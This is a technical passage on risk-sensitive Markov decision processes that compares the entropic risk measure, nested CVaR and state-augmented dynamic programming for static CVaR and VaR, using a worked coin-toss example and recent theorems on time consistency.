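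The agent wants this number to be as small as possible. As with the expected return, the weights are never negative, so it can minimise the last mean in each state s' separately. Write the smallest value as exp(−β·V(s', t + 1)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/β turns the minimum into a maximum:

V(s, t) = max over a of −(1/β) · log Σ p(s' | s, a) · exp(−β·[r(s, a, s') + V(s', t + 1)]).

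This is the Bellman recursion with ERM in place of the mean. It dates to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. Rewards already earned multiply the average for every option by the same positive factor, so they do not affect the ranking and the agent need not remember them. Some deterministic Markov policy is therefore optimal among all policies, just as for the expected return.

The reweighting form gives another view of why ERM succeeds where CVaR fails. With q for the true probabilities, ERM is also a worst-case mean, but one with a price instead of a limit:

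ERM_β(X) = min over ξ of { Σ ξ(ω)·X(ω) + (1/β) · Σ ξ(ω)·log(ξ(ω)/q(ω)) }.

The second sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far ξ departs from q. Under CVaR's cap, changing the coin's odds leaves less room for changing the gamble's. Relative entropy has no such cap, and it adds up over stages. For a two-stage change, it equals the relative entropy of the change to the coin plus the average relative entropy of the changes to what follows. The worst-case probabilities at H therefore don't depend on how the coin's odds are changed. For the gamble plan at β = 0.1, the worst case raises the gamble's chance of paying 0 from 0.2 to 0.93 and lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.37. The mean falls to about 7.3, the penalty for changing the probabilities is about 5.0, and the ERM is their sum, 12.3.

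### The same choice before and after the toss

At H, the average exponential is exp(−9β) for the safe option and 0.2 + 0.8·exp(−40β) for the gamble, and the agent picks the option with the smaller average. At the start, each plan's average is half of its option's average at H, plus 0.5·exp(−10β) for the payment at T. Halving both averages and adding the same term to each doesn't change which is smaller, so the agent prefers the same option at the start as at H.

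| β | Safe, at H | Gamble, at H | Safe, from the start | Gamble, from the start | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 9 | 32 | 9.5 | 21 | gamble |
| 0.1 | 9 | 15.39 | 9.49 | 12.34 | gamble |
| 0.2 | 9 | 8.04 | 9.48 | 8.92 | safe |
| ∞ (worst case) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | safe |

The best choice switches from the gamble to the safe option at β ≈ 0.1785, where the two averages are equal. Neither the payment at T nor the probability of heads affects this value, although both could change the best choice under CVaR or VaR. Raising the prize from 40 to four million moves the switch only to log(5)/9 ≈ 0.1788.

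In the earlier example with state M, the best policy for CVaR gambles after earning nothing and plays safe after earning 10. An ERM agent ignores past earnings, so it makes the same choice in both cases unless β is exactly at the value where its preference switches. At that value it is indifferent between all four policies, so no β singles out the one that is best for CVaR.

### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

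Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that no other measure of the final distribution behaves this way. Their theorem concerns a family of valuations: ρ(X) at the start, and ρ(X | t) at each later time t, which may depend on everything known by then. Stated for rewards, the premises are:

- **Basic rules.** A return of zero has value zero. A return that is higher in every outcome never gets a lower value. Adding an amount already known at time t raises the value at time t by exactly that amount.
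- **Law invariance.** At the start, returns with the same distribution have the same value.
- **Time consistency.** Replacing a return by its value at time t leaves the value at the start unchanged: ρ(X) = ρ(ρ(X | t)).
- **Relevance.** A position that can lose a fixed amount with positive probability, and can never gain, has a value strictly below zero.
- **A rich enough probability space.** Every period brings a new random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the past, so lotteries with any distribution can occur at any stage.

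It follows that ρ is ERM for some β, and that the later values are ERM with the same β, computed from the conditional distributions. β can be any real number or infinity, where 0 gives the mean and infinity gives the worst case. Negative values describe an agent that seeks risk. Taking the best possible outcome as the measure is excluded, because it ignores every loss that is not certain and so fails relevance.

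The original proof approximates an arbitrary return by a random walk stopped at a suitable time, which takes many periods. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two periods are enough. Its proof starts with a lottery in the second period that is independent of the first. The lottery's value after the first period cannot depend on what happened in that period. Suppose the value were higher after event A than after an equally likely event B. Then "if A happens, pay a fee and play" and "if B happens, pay the same fee and play" would have the same distribution, but for a suitable fee, time consistency and relevance would give them different values at the start.

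It follows that replacing any part of a lottery with that part's value does not change the value of the whole. If a distribution consists of lottery μ with probability p and lottery ν otherwise, it has the same value as a lottery that pays the value of μ with probability p and the value of ν otherwise. This requirement is strict because one can divide the same distribution in infinitely many ways, and every division must give the same value. CVaR does not meet it, as the gamble plan showed.

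By a classical theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti, the only valuations left, apart from the worst case, are certainty equivalents of an expected utility. They have the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some continuous, increasing function u. By the rule about known amounts, adding m to every outcome must raise the value by m, so u(x + m) must be a linear function of u(x) for every m. The only functions u with this property are straight lines, which give the mean, and exponentials, which give ERM.

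Requiring coherence as well removes almost everything that is left. A coherent measure doubles when the return doubles, but ERM satisfies

ERM_β(cX) = c · ERM_{βc}(X) for c > 0,

so scaling the return also changes the caution. The two sides of the coherence condition agree for all returns only when β is 0 or infinite. Anyone who wants law invariance, time consistency, relevance and coherence together must choose between the mean and the worst case.

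### Which premises matter most

The rule about known amounts is needed to single out the entropic measure. Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version without the rule, in which any continuous, strictly increasing utility function is allowed. In *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) find the same division in continuous time, for measures generated by a class of stochastic differential equations. Dropping the rule there allows a large family of measures instead of only the entropic form. They also apply the result to shortfall risk, the smallest amount of capital that keeps an expected loss function below a limit, and find that it is time consistent only if the loss function is linear or exponential.

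Dropping the rule does not help much in an MDP, where rewards arrive along the way. With another utility function, a reward already earned can change how the agent ranks what follows, so the agent has to remember it. Beiglböck and colleagues relax the other premise, law invariance, by letting the risk measure also depend on when uncertainty resolves, which again allows the nested risk measures of the next section.

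### The matching result for Markov decision processes

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same family by asking which objectives backward planning can optimise. They consider undiscounted MDPs with a fixed number of steps. Their planner has more information than the ordinary recursion because it computes the full distribution of the return for every action in each state. It keeps the distribution that scores best on the objective and passes it back to the previous step. An objective counts as optimisable if this procedure finds an optimal policy in every such MDP.

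They first prove that a qualifying objective must satisfy two conditions. To do so, they build a small MDP in which the procedure fails if either condition does not hold. One of these, independence, requires that mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. The tree tests this condition because the coin mixes each option, the safe one or the gamble, with the same payment of 10 at T. CVaR at level 0.5 and VaR at level 0.15 both fail the test.

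The translation condition requires that adding the same known reward to two distributions never reverses their ranking. The threshold probability fails this condition. With a target of 10, the safe reward of 9 always misses and the gamble misses with probability 0.2, so the gamble is better. If the agent has already earned 1, the safe option always reaches the target, so it is better.

For continuous objectives, independence leads to an expected utility E[f(X)], by the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. To see what translation adds, let φ(h) be the certain amount that the agent finds as good as an even chance of 0 or h. This equivalence has to survive the addition of any x:

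½·f(x) + ½·f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating twice in h and setting h = 0 gives f''(x) = 4φ''(0)·f'(x). The solutions are again straight lines and exponentials. So the mean and ERM, with β of either sign, are the only continuous objectives that qualify, up to transformations that preserve every ranking. "Continuous" here means that moving probability a short distance changes the objective only a little. VaR is not continuous in this sense, so this final step does not cover it, but it has already failed independence.

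This result also means that storing whole return distributions does not enable a planner to optimise CVaR, even though CVaR depends on the whole distribution. The planner must still choose at H before it considers T. Once it has kept the gamble's distribution and discarded the safe option's, it cannot recover the better plan, however much detail it has about the gamble.

Both theorems are about measures that work in every problem. Other measures can still work in some problems. For example, with CVaR at level 0.9, the gamble is better both at H and from the start, so the recursion finds the right plan for this tree.

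### Discounting makes the policy depend on time

The derivation above gives every reward full weight. With a discount factor γ, the future return enters the exponential as γ·R(t + 1), and the scaling rule gives

ERM_β(γ·R(t + 1)) = γ · ERM_{βγ}(R(t + 1)).

The discount factor comes out, but β shrinks by the same factor. Marthe and colleagues trace the idea of adjusting the utility at every step to a 1987 paper by Chung and Sobel. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, build it into the value function:

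V(s, t) = max over a of ERM_{βγ^t}( r(s, a) + γ·V(S', t + 1) ),

where S' is the random next state. The best policy is still deterministic and still needs no history, but it is no longer stationary. Suppose the choice at H can come up at any step of a long run, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. The effective β is 0.197 at step 4 and 0.177 at step 5, so the agent takes the safe option up to step 4 and gambles from step 5 on. At step 5, the payments of 9 and 40 are worth only 5.3 and 23.6 at the start, and an ERM agent worries less when the stakes are smaller.

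This brings back a form of inconsistency. An agent that starts over at step 5 with β = 0.3 would take the safe option, contrary to the original plan. The plan stays consistent only if the agent keeps valuing outcomes as of the start, which means reducing β as time passes.

An infinite run would require a different rule for every step. Hau and colleagues avoid this by using the recursion only before some step T and following the ordinary risk-neutral policy from then on, which works because the effective β tends to zero. If the return varies over a range of at most Δ, the loss is at most β·γ^(2T)·Δ²/8. One factor γ^T comes from discounting the error back to the start, and the other from the smaller β at step T. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, using the recursion for 61 steps keeps the loss below 0.01. Stopping at step T and acting arbitrarily afterwards gives an error that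 shrinks only like γ^T, so it needs at least twice as many steps for the same accuracy.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) finds that discounting is just as restrictive in a different problem, where the transition probabilities are uncertain and the risk measure applies to the expected return. The paper requires one fixed measure to satisfy the Bellman equation at every step, which forces the measure to scale with the return and so excludes ERM. Among monotone, law-invariant measures, only the worst and best cases remain, along with the mean if the probabilities are drawn afresh at each step.

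### A recursive variant and the cost of learning it

One can also keep β fixed and apply ERM at every step, so that V(s) is the maximum over actions a of r(s, a) + γ·ERM_β(V(S')). This recursive variant has an optimal stationary policy, but with discounting it is a different objective from the ERM of the total return, and it belongs with the nested measures.

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study how many samples an algorithm needs to learn this variant from a simulator that it can query for any state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the permitted error. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples for learning the optimal values are:

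| Objective | Sufficient | Necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) |
| Recursive ERM | SA · exp(2\|β\|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) | SA · exp(\|β\|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²β²) |

The number of samples needed to find a good policy has the same lower bound, and its upper bound is larger by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ)². The two bounds for recursive ERM differ by a factor of two in the exponent, so the exact rate is open, but exponential growth is unavoidable. With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the necessary number of samples is about 490 million times SA/ε², compared with 8,000 times SA/ε² for the expected return. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor in the lower bound falls to about 7.

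The exponential weights may explain this. Discounted returns can range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so the lowest return has exp(β/(1 − γ)) times the weight of the highest. A bad outcome can therefore matter even if it is so rare that a learner would need a very large sample to see it once. These bounds do not carry over automatically to the ERM of the total discounted return, where the effective β falls from step to step.

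### Units and the choice of β

Since βX must be a pure number, β has units of one over reward. Changing the unit of reward without changing β changes the agent's preferences. Hau and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker who prefers one investment when counting in dollars and another when counting in cents. On the tree, an agent with β = 0.1 gambles at H if payments are in dollars. If it counts in cents and keeps β = 0.1, it plays safe, as an agent with β = 10 would when counting in dollars. Dividing β by 100 when switching from dollars to cents keeps the agent's preferences the same.

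A real change in the stakes has the same effect, and no conversion removes it. With β = 0.1, the agent prefers the gamble to a safe 9, but if every payment doubles, it prefers the safe 18. This is defensible, since many people would accept a bet for small sums and refuse it for large ones. But a β chosen for one problem may be far too cautious in another with larger rewards, whereas VaR and CVaR at a fixed level rank plans the same way at every scale.

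The greater practical difficulty is choosing β. A regulator or a clinic can say that it cares about the worst 5% of outcomes, but few people could say whether their β is 0.1 or 0.2, and on the tree that difference determines which plan is chosen. Hau and colleagues set β to 0.5 arbitrarily, because no general method finds the β that matches a given level. In one of their test problems, a swimmer in a river, the resulting policy had a CVaR of 217 at level 0.1, while the policy that maximised the expected return had 379. Entropic Value at Risk, covered in a later section, starts from a level and optimises over β, so the user doesn't have to guess it.

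## Nested risk measures: changing the goal so that the recursion holds

With CVaR in place of the mean, the Bellman recursion selected the gamble on the tree and gave it a value of 10. This was a mistake, because the gamble plan's CVaR is only 8. One can instead keep the recursion and change the goal, defining a plan's value as the number the recursion computes. This value is a nested risk measure, which applies CVaR or another risk measure again at every step to the value of what follows.

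### The recursion and its policies

For a fixed policy, the nested CVaR at time t is the CVaR, given the current state, of the next reward plus the nested CVaR at time t + 1. The best policy therefore satisfies

V(s, t) = max over a of CVaR_α( r(s, a, S') + V(S', t + 1) ),

where S' is the random next state and V is zero after the last step. Ruszczyński, in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, published in 2010, introduced a wider class called Markov risk measures. They replace CVaR with any suitable one-step measure that depends only on the current state, the transition probabilities and the values of the successors. One example is the worst case. Another is the mean minus a multiple of the expected shortfall below the mean.

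The earlier proof for the expected return also applies to a nested measure, because the measure has the tower property by construction, each of its steps is monotone, and adding a known reward changes a step's value by exactly that reward. Some deterministic Markov policy is therefore at least as good as every deterministic history-dependent one. The tower property and monotonicity also make the measure time consistent.

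With a discount factor γ, the recursion also works for infinite runs. As with the expected return, each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeating it converges to a single solution. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) proves this for quite general models and finds that the optimal policy is stationary.

*Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) shows that for some risk measures a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one. This cannot happen with nested CVaR because, in the threshold form, a random mix of two actions has to use one threshold z for both, while each action alone can use its own best threshold. The mix is therefore worth no more than the average of the two.

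These simple policies cannot always achieve the best static CVaR. In the earlier example with state M, the best plan at level 0.2 gambles after earning nothing and plays safe after earning 10, which gives a static CVaR of 9.5. An agent that maximises nested CVaR at the same level plays safe in both cases and gets a static CVaR of 9.

### One distribution, three values

The nested value of a plan depends on the order in which the agent learns the results, as well as on the distribution of its return. For example, the gamble plan returns 0, 10 or 40 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. With the level fixed at 0.5, changing only this order can change the plan's nested value.

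| What the agent learns first | Values after the first step | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| the coin toss, as in the tree | 10 or 24, equally likely | 10 |
| everything at once | the return itself | 8 |
| the result of the gamble | 0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.8 | 6 |

In the last row, the agent commits to the gamble in advance and learns its result before the coin lands. If the gamble has failed, the outcome is 0 or 10 depending on the toss, which has a CVaR of 0. If it has succeeded, the outcome is 10 or 40, which has a CVaR of 10. The safe plan has a value of 9 in all three cases, so which plan is better depends only on the order in which the agent learns the results.

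According to Beiglböck and colleagues, the value depends instead on what they call the adapted law of the return, which is its distribution together with how information about it arrives. For two steps, this is a distribution over distributions. In the tree's order, the gamble plan gives an even chance of "10 for certain" or "0 with probability 0.2 and 40 with probability 0.8". In the reverse order, it gives a 0.2 chance of "0 or 10, equally likely" and a 0.8 chance of "10 or 40, equally likely". Both orders give the same final distribution after averaging over the first step, but their adapted laws differ.

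Their main theorem concerns time-consistent measures that satisfy the relevance condition of the Kupper–Schachermayer theorem and a mild continuity condition, in a model where every period brings new randomness. Under these conditions, the value at the start depends only on the adapted law if and only if each step applies a law-invariant static measure to the conditional distribution of the next step's value. These one-step measures can be chosen freely and may differ between periods. The full measure is coherent if and only if every one-step measure is. In that case, each step takes the lowest value over a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Nested CVaR is the simplest case, with one level throughout. Fan and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Process-Based Risk Measures for Observable and Partially Observable Discrete-Time Controlled Systems*, had already derived a similar representation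 by static law-invariant measures for controlled processes.

Time consistency therefore leaves many risk measures to choose from if the measure may depend on when information arrives. Whether it should is less clear. An investor who has to meet margin calls has good reason to care when bad news arrives. But in many models the modeller chooses the length of a step for convenience, and a nested measure makes the objective depend on that choice.

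### A hundred coin flips

Suppose an agent collects 10 for each head in 100 fair coin flips and has no decisions to make. The return has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50, and its static CVaR at level 0.5 is about 460. Its nested CVaR at the same level is 0. The worst half of the outcomes of the last flip is tails, which pays nothing, so the last flip is worth 0. The same holds for every earlier flip. The nested value therefore equals the return from 100 tails in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

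The result depends heavily on how often the agent hears the results:

| Flips per report | Nested CVaR at level 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 460 |
| 50 | 444 |
| 10 | 377 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 1 | 0 |

For independent rewards, nested CVaR is the sum of the CVaRs of the separate steps, so the deduction for risk grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under static CVaR, the deduction grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Since CVaR is coherent, pooling rewards never lowers their total value, so nested CVaR never exceeds static CVaR in such a problem.

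A less cautious level at each step can make the nested value match the static one, but the level needed depends on the problem. For 100 flips, a nested level of about 0.93 reproduces the static value of 460. For ten flips, the matching level is about 0.80.

Gagne and Dayan give an example where the same effect changes a decision. At level 0.1, the agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a route that pays 2 with probability 0.9 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5. The loss of 5 occurs only if four random steps in a row go badly, each with probability 0.1. Nested CVaR treats the bad branch as certain at every step and so values the route at −5, which leads the agent to take the certain loss. In their simulated grid, the nested agent leaves on the left from the first square, unlike the precommitted and replanning agents.

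### When nesting is too optimistic

On the tree, nesting errs in the other direction, giving a value of 10 to a plan whose static CVaR is 8. The gamble's possible return of 0 lies inside the branch at H, which looks like the good branch because its value is 24. The CVaR at the start covers only the worse half of the toss, which is T, so it leaves out the return of 0. This can happen only because the later risk depends on the earlier outcome.

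The nested value can exceed the static CVaR by any amount. Iancu and colleagues show this with an example that refutes practitioners' common assumption that compounding a cautious measure must make it more cautious. The example has 16 equally likely scenarios in four groups of four. The first step reveals the group and the second reveals the scenario. When the example is stated in terms of rewards, every scenario in two of the groups loses 1. In each of the other two groups, two scenarios lose 1 and two gain, say, 100. At level 0.75, the worst twelve scenarios all lose 1, so the static CVaR is −1. The nested value is (−1 − 1 + 100)/3 ≈ 32.7 for each mixed group and (−1 − 1 + 32.7)/3 ≈ 10.2 for the whole. A larger gain raises the nested value, but the static CVaR stays at −1.

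### Bounding a static measure with a consistent one

Iancu and colleagues ask which nested measures are reliably on one side of a given static measure, and how close they can get. Their results cover a broad class of static measures that includes CVaR. Using the mean at one of two steps and the static measure at the other always gives an optimistic bound, whichever step has the mean. For a pessimistic bound, the worst case has to come at the last step. On the tree at level 0.5, where the static CVaRs are 9 and 8, the combinations give:

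| At the start | At H | Safe plan | Gamble plan | Compared with static CVaR, in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | CVaR | 9.5 | 17 | never lower |
| CVaR | mean | 9 | 10 | never lower |
| CVaR | CVaR | 9 | 10 | either |
| worst case | CVaR | 9 | 10 | either |
| CVaR | worst case | 9 | 0 | never higher |

Nested CVaR with levels α₁, …, α_T is never below static CVaR at the product of those levels, because in the reweighting form step t can multiply a probability by at most 1/α_t, and all steps together by at most the product of these factors. For example, nested CVaR with two steps at level 0.5 is never more cautious than static CVaR at level 0.25. For the gamble plan, this static CVaR is 6, which equals the nested value when the agent learns the result of the gamble first.

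This rule gives a loose bound over many steps. For 100 flips, it guarantees an upper bound on static CVaR at level 0.5 only if the level at each step is at least 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.993. The nested value is then 496.5, which is close to the mean of 500 and far from the static value of 460.

On the pessimistic side, the tightest coherent and time-consistent bound has an exact description for any coherent static measure. At each node of the tree, collect all the one-step probabilities that the static measure's reweightings permit there, and then allow every combination of them across nodes. For CVaR at level α, the result is again a nested CVaR, but with a level that varies from node to node. At a node that the process reaches with probability p, the rule is:

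- if p ≤ 1 − α, use the worst case;
- otherwise, use CVaR at level (p − 1 + α)/p.

The worst case enters the bound because, when a node's probability p is small enough, a static reweighting can move almost all probability to other branches. It can then put whatever probability remains at the node on its worst outcome. At level 0.05, this applies to every node with a probability of 0.95 or less, so the bound uses the worst case almost everywhere after the first few steps.

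On the tree, H has probability 0.5, so the bound at level 0.5 uses the worst case there. The bound is 0 for the gamble plan and 9 for the safe plan, so maximizing it selects the safe plan, which has the better static CVaR. But it would still select the safe plan if the gamble failed only once in a thousand times, even though the gamble plan's static CVaR would then be 9.99. The levels also depend on the probability of reaching each node. If earlier actions affect that probability, a planner working backwards does not yet know which level to use.

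Iancu and colleagues compare optimistic and pessimistic bounds by the largest possible ratio between the nested and static values for nonnegative losses. Suppose every node of a two-step tree has ten equally likely successors and the static level is 0.04. Their formulas give √0.04 = 0.2 as the best level for both steps of an optimistic bound, and the static value of a loss is then at most twice the nested one. The best pessimistic bound can be four times the static value. In two-step problems, the optimistic bound is always closer by this ratio, but over many steps it is much harder to compute. For the broader class of measures, even finding the ratio is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

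### Infinite values without discounting

Nested CVaR can be infinite even when the expected total cost is small. Suppose a broken machine costs 1 per day and each day's repair succeeds with probability 0.5. The expected total cost is 2, and the average of the worst half of total costs is 3. But nested CVaR at level 0.5 averages over the worst half of each day's outcomes, in which the repair always fails, so the nested cost is infinite. At level 0.6, the calculation gives failure a probability of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 each day, and the nested cost is 6.

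In a later version of their paper, Çavuş and Ruszczyński derive conditions under which the risk over an infinite undiscounted run is finite, and they call systems that meet these conditions "risk transient". The process must end with probability one, and it must also end quickly enough under the reweighted probabilities.

### Learning a nested objective from samples

A learner that sees only sampled transitions must also estimate the one-step risk measure from them. This is easy for an average over next states, but most one-step risk measures are not averages. CVaR is an exception because it can be written as the maximum, over a threshold z, of an average. If the learner chooses z along with each action, every observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of that average.

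In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2025, revised November 2026), Ruszczyński and Zhang design risk measures to be easy to estimate. Their "mini-batch" measure applies a coherent risk measure to N possible next states drawn from a simulator, then averages the result over all possible samples. Even N = 2, with the worse of the two draws taken as the value, is useful. On the tree, this values the gamble at H at 0.64 · 40 = 25.6, since both draws have to succeed, and the whole gamble plan at 13.9. Because N stays fixed, averaging over sampled batches gives an unbiased estimate of the goal itself.

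For large problems, they assume that each state and action has d known features that determine how a set of unknown basic risk measures combine. Their method's regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over K runs of H stages, then grows at most like d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per run tends to zero as K grows, but with N = 2 draws the factor N^(H−1) is 512 for ten stages and 524,288 for twenty. This factor is also the most that the worst-of-N measure can multiply the probability of a path. Because the regret bound is only an upper bound, a learner may need fewer runs than it suggests. They tested the method on an assignment problem with a known solution and a bandit problem with a short horizon.

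### Should the goal be nested?

The most direct argument for nesting is that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent risk measure is a composition of one-step measures. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) recommend nested measures for robots on these grounds in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. They also endorse Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen, which nested measures satisfy. They argue that if the one-step measure is sensible, every assessment the robot makes is sensible too.

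Majumdar and Pavone's own axioms weaken the case for the recommendation, however. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit to cover each robot's possible costs, and they require equal deposits for equal cost distributions. A nested measure meets this requirement at each step but not for the total cost, so two robots with the same distribution of total cost could need different deposits if the failures of one become apparent earlier. They concede that nested measures are harder to interpret and ask whether the conflict between consistency and interpretability can be avoided. If an interpretable measure has to depend only on the distribution of the total cost, then by the Kupper–Schachermayer theorem only the entropic family is also consistent.

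Iancu and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a risk manager has to specify a measure for every future step, and that the resulting overall measure bears no simple relation to any of them. For example, if a regulator asks for the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, using a 5% level at every step does not produce it.

Rudloff and colleagues reply that the nested value has an economic meaning as a certainty equivalent built up step by step. On the tree, 24 is the certain amount the agent would accept at H in place of the gamble, and 10 is the amount it would accept at the start in place of an even chance of 10 or 24. This interpretation explains the agent's choices but gives no guarantee about final outcomes, since the worst half of the plan's returns still averages 8. In their portfolio example, the nested investor keeps everything in the riskless asset, as the foreseeing investor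 does. Nesting therefore does worse on the static objective than a plan the investor could stick to, but it avoids the larger loss from abandoning such a plan.

Nested CVaR can also be defended on the grounds that the model may be wrong. It equals the worst-case expected return when an opponent may multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α, choosing anew at every step. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* establishes a connection of this kind with robust decision problems, in which the true probabilities are uncertain. A value of 0 for the hundred flips is reasonable if every coin might be loaded, but absurd if the coins are known to be fair. Someone who trusts the model and cares only about the final total can treat the nested level as a tuning parameter, but still has to judge the resulting policy by its static CVaR.

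## Remembering the running total: an exact method and its cost

An agent can maximise static CVaR by dynamic programming if it remembers how much it has earned. In the example with state M, past earnings were the only part of the history that the best plan used. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, proved that, in general, a policy that uses only the current state and one extra number can do as well as any policy that uses more of the history.

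### Fixing the threshold first

The method starts from the threshold form of CVaR. Maximising CVaR means maximising over both the policy π and the threshold z, and the order of two maximisations does not matter:

max over π of CVaR_α(X) = max over z of ( z − (1/α) · min over π of E[(z − X)⁺] ).

For a given z, the inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below z. The shortfall depends on the whole return, so a recursion on the states alone cannot handle it. But suppose the state also includes y, the amount still needed to reach z. This amount starts at z, and a reward of r lowers it to y − r. When the run ends, the shortfall is simply y⁺, which is y if y is positive and zero otherwise. Write W(s, y, t) for the smallest expected shortfall from state s at time t. After the last step W is y⁺, and before that

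W(s, y, t) = min over a of Σ p(s' | s, a) · W(s', y − r(s, a, s'), t + 1).

This is the ordinary Bellman recursion for an expected cost, in a larger MDP whose states are the pairs (s, y). The proof for the expected return therefore applies here too, and some deterministic rule based on s, y and the time is optimal among all policies. The final step is to find the z that maximises z − W(start, z, 0)/α. To follow the resulting policy, the agent sets y to the best z, subtracts each reward from y as it arrives, and looks up the action for the current s, y and time.

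The level α does not appear in the recursion, so a table of W that covers every relevant value of y gives the best plan at every level. Only the search over z has to be repeated for each new level.

With a discount factor γ, the remaining need becomes (y − r)/γ after each step, and the right-hand side of the recursion is multiplied by γ. Dividing by γ expresses the need in the units of the next step's rewards, so the same rule can apply at every step. Over an infinite horizon, the best policy is then stationary on the pairs (s, y).

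The agent's caution depends on how much it still needs. If the lowest possible future reward already covers the need, W is zero and every action is equally good, so expected return can break the tie. If the agent needs more than it could still earn, it will fall short whatever happens, so minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the expected reward. An agent that has fallen far behind is therefore risk-neutral. Gagne and Dayan saw this in their grid, where the precommitted agent kept heading right even from the bottom row.

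Bäuerle and Ott also use the method to interpret CVaR in a time-consistent way. If an agent expressed its risk aversion by choosing z directly instead of α, it would never want to change its plan, because the rest of an optimal plan stays optimal for the remaining need.

### The search on the tree

No rewards arrive before H, so the agent still needs the full z there. The safe option leaves a shortfall of (z − 9)⁺, and for z between 0 and 40 the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 0.2 · z. The two are equal at z = 11.25. The safe option is better below that value and the gamble above it. At level 0.5, the search over z gives:

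| z | Best choice at H | Expected shortfall from the start | z − 2 · shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | safe | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | safe | 0.5 | 9 |
| 11.25 | either | 1.75 | 7.75 |
| 20 | gamble | 7 | 6 |
| 40 | gamble | 19 | 2 |

The maximum is 9, which the safe plan attains for any z from 9 to 10. The recursion with CVaR in place of the mean did not produce this correct answer.

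The state M offers the same options as H, so the agent again switches between them when it needs 11.25. At level 0.2, the best threshold is z = 19. The expected shortfall is 0.2 · 19 = 3.8 if the agent has earned nothing and zero if it has earned 10, which averages to 1.9. The value is therefore 19 − 5 · 1.9 = 9.5, as before.

The search over z needs care because the function can have several peaks. In the example with M, it reaches 9 at z = 9, falls to about 5.6 at z = 11.25 and then rises to 9.5 at z = 19. A search that started at z = 9 and only moved uphill would stop there and return a worse plan. The function is concave for any single policy, but the maximum over several policies need not be. In a finite problem, it is enough to try every possible total, since each policy's best values of z include a quantile of its return. With M, the possible totals are 0, 9, 10, 19, 40 and 50.

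The same approach works for a wider family of measures called optimized certainty equivalents, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz survey. They have the form

max over z of ( z + E[u(X − z)] )

for a concave utility function u. One can think of z as an amount that the agent consumes today, leaving X − z for later. CVaR has u(x) = −(1/α) · (−x)⁺, which penalises shortfalls and ignores surpluses. An exponential u gives ERM, for which the extra number turns out to be unnecessary. For any other u, one fixes z, finds the policy with the highest expected utility by remembering the running total, and then searches over z.

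### The same method for Value at Risk

The best VaR is the highest target that some policy misses with probability at most α, so the inner problem is to minimise the probability of ending below a target z. The recursion is the same as for W, except that the final cost is 1 if y is still positive and 0 otherwise. The technique predates its use for CVaR. White applied it to probability criteria in 1993, and Wu and Lin studied the probability of exceeding a target discounted reward in 1999.

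On the tree, the recursion gives these results:

| Target z | Best choice at H | Lowest probability of missing z |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 9 | safe | 0 |
| above 9, up to 10 | gamble | 0.1 |
| above 10, up to 40 | gamble | 0.6 |
| above 40 | either | 1 |

At level 0.15, the highest acceptable target is 10, which again gives the gamble plan. The lowest achievable probability of missing the target never falls as the target rises, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the best target without the risk of stopping at a local maximum.

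Under VaR, the agent at H switches from the safe option to the gamble when the amount it needs passes 9, instead of 11.25 under CVaR. If it needs 10, the safe option leaves it 1 short. Under CVaR this is a small loss, so the agent accepts it. Under VaR, missing the target by 1 is as bad as missing it by 10, so the agent gambles.

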